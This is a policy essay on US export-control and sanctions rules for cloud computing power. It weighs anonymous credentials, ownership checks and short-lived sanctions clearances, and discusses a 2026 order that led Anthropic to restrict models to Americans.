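A cloud company would also have had 15 days to report any foreign customer whose job could produce a large model useful for cyberattacks. The report would have contained the customer's name, address and payment details, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the measures protecting the finished model from theft.

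The Commerce Secretary could have exempted a cloud company, or a type of account, from the identification rules if the company had a good programme for detecting abuse. The Secretary would have considered, among other things, whether the company had joined others in detecting attacks through "privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics". A company might have used this exemption to offer anonymous accounts with blocklists and use limits. But the exemption did not cover the training reports, so the government would still have received the names of foreign customers training the largest models.

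President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The rule was still a proposal that March, and no final version is known to have appeared by December 2026. The Commerce Department has since focused on chips and on companies with links to China.

### From selling chips to renting them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has not treated renting out computing power as an export. According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, BIS has published opinions to this effect since 2009. The brief cites reports that China could rent the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would increase its access to advanced computing power by about 60%.

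BIS can still control the chips themselves. In May 2025 it warned chip sellers and cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew that Chinese companies would use the chips to train models for weapons or military intelligence. It recommended that they check who owns new customers, and listed warning signs. The guidance left companies to choose how to avoid supporting such training.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, lets American companies apply to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to buyers in China. The applicant must describe how the buyer will check its own customers. It must also name any customers who will rent the chips remotely and are located in, or have an ultimate parent company in, one of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Customers without those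 links need not be named, so an anonymous proof that a customer has none might be enough for that part of the application.

Congress has considered giving BIS direct power over remote access. The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, 2026). The bill would let BIS require licences when a foreign person uses controlled items over a network and the use could seriously threaten national security. It does not specify what facts a cloud company must collect, so BIS would decide later whether to ask for names. The Senate's version covers only rented infrastructure and only users linked to a few countries, while the House's wording also appears to cover finished software, so it might apply to AI models. A separate bill from June, described in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI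 Loophole* (2026), would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) without waiting for the new power. The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A foreign data centre that starts serving such companies after receiving its chips also needs a licence, and those already doing so have 90 days to get one. Because the rule controls the movement and use of exported chips, it appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States.

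Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several linked ones. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Those 760 chips would take more than two years to do what the 10,000 chips in the earlier example did in 60 days. The rule therefore affects much smaller customers than Egan and Heim had in mind, which makes the group of affected customers larger and so offers them more anonymity.

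The threshold limits how many chips a customer uses at once, rather than how many operations it buys in a month. A compute budget with serial numbers could enforce this limit if each unit allowed the use of one chip for one hour. A company with 700 units an hour could then use at most 700 chips at a time, even across several data centres.

### What the rules ask for

Outside the United States, the rules differ widely. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission about models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it does not require cloud companies to identify their customers. European sanctions restrict the supply of AI and high-performance computing services to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia. China's 2023 rules on synthetic media require services to verify users' real identities. Since July 2025, a Chinese state service has been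 able to confirm a person's identity to a platform without sharing their name, but the state can still identify the person.

| Rule or proposal | What the company has to establish | Name, record or result? |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | Who large customers and their owners are | Name and record |
| American cloud proposal, 2024 | Who foreign customers and their owners are | Name and record |
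| Chinese synthetic media rules, 2023 | The user's real identity | Name, or confirmation from the state |
| BIS guidance, May 2025 | That the chips will not serve certain weapons or intelligence users | Result |
| BIS chip-export rule, January 2026 | Which remote users have links to eight places | Names of those users, result for others |
| House bill, January 2026 | Left to BIS | Not specified |
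| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | That no user is a foreign national | Result |
| BIS remote-access rule, November 2026 | How much computing power goes to companies with certain parents | Result, after checks on ownership |

Several of the American rules require only a result, but a company cannot be sure that an anonymous proof would satisfy them. The November rule requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoids finding out. A data centre that accepted anonymous customers might appear to be doing that. It could respond that it had required a signed statement about each customer's parent company, which is better evidence than a ticked box on a form. BIS is accepting comments on the November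 rule until 19 January 2027, so a cloud company could ask BIS whether such a credential counts.

Designers also have to choose the right attribute, because the rules define foreignness in different ways. The 2024 proposal treated anyone physically in the United States as American. The June order excluded foreign nationals even if they lived there. For chips, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) reports that a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence because of where its parent is based. A Chinese engineer in California who works for an American company would count as American under the 2024 proposal and foreign under the June order, while under the chip rules only the employer would matter.

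### Why sanctions screening resists a simple proof

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, keeps the main American list of people and companies that Americans may not do business with. A customer can prove in zero knowledge that its name differs from every name on the list, but this is weak evidence that the customer isn't listed, because the same name can be spelled in several ways. The Russian first name Юрий, for example, can appear in English as Yuri, Yuriy, Iurii or Jurij. Changing Yuri to Iurii takes two edits, while changing it to the Japanese name Yuki takes only one. Software that allows enough edits to match Yuri with Iurii will therefore also flag a customer named Yuki. Somebody then has to compare birth dates, addresses and passport numbers to decide whether she is the person on the list.

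OFAC's 50 percent rule also extends sanctions to unlisted companies in which listed people together own at least half, directly or indirectly. Suppose a listed man owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of a laboratory. OFAC treats the holding company as sanctioned and counts its whole stake, so the laboratory is sanctioned too. European banking law, by contrast, multiplies the stakes to find beneficial owners, which would give him 25% of the laboratory. If he sells 1% of the holding company to somebody who is not on the list, the holding company and the laboratory both fall outside OFAC's rule. An issuer therefore needs the full ownership chart to notice when a company's status changes without a change to the list.

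In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a similar ownership rule for its own list of restricted companies, then suspended the rule in November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. An issuer that checks only whether a company's own name is on the list may therefore have to add an ownership check then.

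OFAC can fine a company that did not know it was dealing with a sanctioned customer. Most American sanctions rest on the same emergency-powers statute as the U.S. Department of Commerce's 2024 cloud proposal. The proposal lists the statute's maximum civil fine as $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A cloud company that sold $10 million of computing power to a hidden subsidiary of a sanctioned firm could be fined up to $20 million. Careful checks usually reduce the fine, so a signed clearance from a bank would help, but it would not make the sale legal.

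Banking history suggests that fines of this kind change behaviour. Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely ignored the duty to report cash transactions until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, after which reports rose sharply. Cloud companies might respond to similar fines by collecting more information than the law requires.

Sanctions law also requires companies to freeze a listed customer's property and report it. If an anonymous customer prepays $50,000 for computing power and is then added to the list, the cloud company doesn't know which balance to freeze. The customer could not spend the money once its clearance expired, which has much the same effect as a freeze, but the company still could not report it. Allowing withdrawals without a fresh clearance would be worse, because a sanctioned customer could take the money back.

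### What company credentials can show

Most customers who rent large numbers of chips are companies, so passports can't identify them. Around three million organisations have a *legal entity identifier*, a 20-character code introduced after the 2008 financial crisis so that regulators could tell companies apart. A *verifiable* legal entity identifier is a signed digital credential that proves a company controls its identifier. The company can also sign credentials for its staff, for example to show that a particular engineer may order computing power on its behalf.

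This credential makes a false company name harder to use, but it isn't anonymous, because the code is public and anyone who sees it can look up the company. A customer could hide the code inside a general zero-knowledge proof and reveal only the country of registration. But that is often the wrong fact, because the chip rules depend on the company's ultimate parent.

The identifier system records only parents that include the company in their consolidated accounts. It leaves out human owners, and a company can decline to name a parent for one of several accepted reasons. An investor with 30% of the shares may not appear, although both European banking law and the 2024 cloud proposal would treat that investor as a beneficial owner.

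In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a European Business Wallet, in which companies could store official documents and prove who may sign on their behalf. The wallet would make it easier to present a certificate of ownership, but a register or bank would still have to investigate the owners before signing one. The United States has less official ownership data to support such a certificate. Egan and Heim expected a new federal register of company owners to start in January 2024, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

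Even a perfect ownership certificate would not reveal every hidden customer, because a company can operate chips for a client that owns none of its shares. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) covers a New York Times report that Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba. Speedmatrix could have shown the data centre a genuine credential in its own name without revealing who was using the chips. The November rule covers indirect access, so the data centre needs to know whom its customer works for as well as who owns it.

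An issuer could have the customer sign a promise not to resell access, and could inspect the customer's contracts from time to time. The customer could still lie, as it could under an ordinary identity check. But a suspicious data centre can investigate a named customer itself, by searching company registers, reading news reports and asking other cloud companies, while it has to rely on the issuer to investigate an anonymous one.

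### A clearance that expires in days

The most workable sanctions proof is a dated check by the customer's bank or another screening body. If that body signs the result as a separate, short-lived credential, nobody has to reissue the customer's whole credential whenever the list changes:

1. Enrol: the customer gives the screening body its registration documents, its ownership chart and the identities of its owners. It also proves that it holds a secret key, without revealing the key.
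2. Screen: every morning the body compares the customer and its owners with the latest lists. Its staff resolve any near matches.
3. Sign: the body signs a credential containing the customer's hidden key, the lists it checked, the date of the check and an expiry date three days later. It can also sign whether the ultimate parent is in a restricted country.
4. Show: the customer proves to the cloud company that it holds a clearance for the right lists that has not expired, and that the clearance contains the same key as its licence.
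5. Stop: if the body finds a match, it issues no more clearances and reports the match to the authorities.

The matching key stops a sanctioned company from using someone else's clearance. Collecting clearances at a fixed time each day prevents the screening body from learning when the customer is active.

If the authorities add a company to the list an hour after its morning check, the company can keep buying computing power for almost three days, and the cloud company would be breaking the law the whole time. Most of that gap would close if the clearance stated the version number of each list and the cloud company rejected any clearance that did not match the current version. But a failure at the screening body on a day when a list changed would then stop every customer from working.

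A long training job also needs repeated checks. If each clearance lasts three days, a 60-day job needs 20. The cloud company can link all 20 because they belong to the same job, but it need not learn anything else about the customer from them.

This arrangement would require OFAC to say whether a cloud company may rely on such a clearance, and what happens when the screening body makes a mistake. Without an answer, the cloud company bears the risk of a decision it can't inspect. It might accept that risk for a $20 chatbot subscription, but it would probably ask for the ownership chart for a $10 million contract.

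### Whether a citizenship proof would have kept the models on

The order that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 required that no foreign national have access to them. A proof of citizenship seems well suited to that requirement, but the order's legal basis and scope were unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), written before the order's terms were public, judged that the Commerce Department had most likely used its power to "inform" a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department had often done this for chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never for all foreign nationals.

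The letter turned out to rely on controls against military-intelligence users. According to IAPS, the letter applied to "the sending or taking of the model out of the United States", and it is unclear whether this includes answering a foreign customer's question while the model stays on an American server. If it does not, Anthropic might have been able to keep serving foreign customers without a nationality check. Anthropic evidently read the letter as covering remote use, and a company facing criminal penalties had good reason to read it cautiously.

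On that reading, Anthropic could have kept the models running only for people who proved they were American. The best document for this is a passport, whose chip contains a signed statement of nationality. Roughly half of Americans have one. Birth certificates also establish citizenship, but they have no chip. Suppose 40 of every 100 users were American, 20 of them had passports, and half of those completed the proof in the first week. Anthropic could then have served 10 of the 40 Americans, and the other 30 would have lost access along with the 60 foreign users.

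A passport check might have excluded permanent residents by mistake, because they hold foreign passports but export regulations normally treat them like citizens. If the order followed the usual definition, they would have needed a proof based on their residence cards. If it did not, that proof would have let in people the government wanted to exclude. Anthropic would have needed the department to confirm on a Friday evening which definition applied.

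Copied passport data would have been a particular worry because border officers in China and Russia routinely read the chips of visiting Americans, and the order was meant to stop those countries' military intelligence services, among others. The proof would therefore have had to involve the chip itself, if the passport supported that, or a comparison of the holder's face with the stored photograph. The holder's phone could do the comparison without sending the photograph to Anthropic, but Anthropic would then have to trust the phone.

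Business accounts would have been harder to check because Anthropic might not know their individual users. Each employee could have proved their nationality separately, or the employer could have vouched that only Americans would use the account. American law limits when employers can treat workers differently because of citizenship, except where another law requires it. An employer's lawyers would have wanted to read the order before relying on that exception, but the government had not published it.

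Many requests come from other companies' products or from automated programs. When a hospital's software sends Claude a note to summarise, no person is there to show a passport. The hospital could prove that it is an American organisation, but the order concerned the people with access, including those who read the summary. Anthropic's foreign employees, whose nationalities it already knew, would also have had to stop working with the models.

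An American who passed the check could still send the model's answers to a colleague in Berlin or sell them to a foreign government. Neither an anonymous proof nor a passport scan prevents this, but a scan on file would at least give investigators a name to start from. An anonymous system would need either an opening key, which can reveal a user's identity, or a limit on questions low enough to make reselling unprofitable.

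A citizenship proof could therefore have kept the models available to some individual Americans, if their software had been ready and the department had accepted the method. It would have helped businesses much less in the first days.

Because such orders are secret, it is hard to prepare for another one. Just Security warned that, without broader rules on AI safety, the department may keep acting through one-off private letters. Anthropic could have built a perfect nationality check before June and then received an order about employers, locations or professions instead. With published standards, companies would know which attributes to support, and issuers could start signing them.

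### Making exclusion easier

A nationality proof that works immediately could make governments more willing to exclude foreigners. The June order cut off everyone, including American companies and government agencies, so influential people had reason to want it lifted, and it lasted 18 days. If Anthropic had been able to exclude only foreigners, most of the people harmed would have been unable to vote in American elections. The government might then have left the order in place for months, and other countries might have copied it.

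One reply is that governments can already exclude people, and that the lack of a precise tool did not protect foreigners in June, when they lost access along with Americans. A nationality check, had one been ready, would at least have let some Americans keep their access, and an anonymous check would have done so without creating a file of everyone's nationality. A government determined to exclude foreigners could also order companies to collect passport scans.

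The reply is right about the first evening but less convincing about the weeks that followed. Foreigners may have regained access sooner because Americans had lost it too, although the new safeguards Anthropic agreed to also helped end the dispute. An anonymous proof could be worse than passport scans in one respect, because companies and users would object to it less, making it easier for a government to impose.

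Designers can't prevent this by leaving nationality out of a new credential, because proofs can already use ordinary passports. Protection would have to come from law, such as a rule that a provider may ask about nationality only under a published order with an end date. A biosafety authority could also leave nationality out of its credentials and certify only that a laboratory is qualified. A model maker that relied on those credentials would be checking whether its customers could handle dangerous knowledge safely, which has more to do with the risk than their nationality does.
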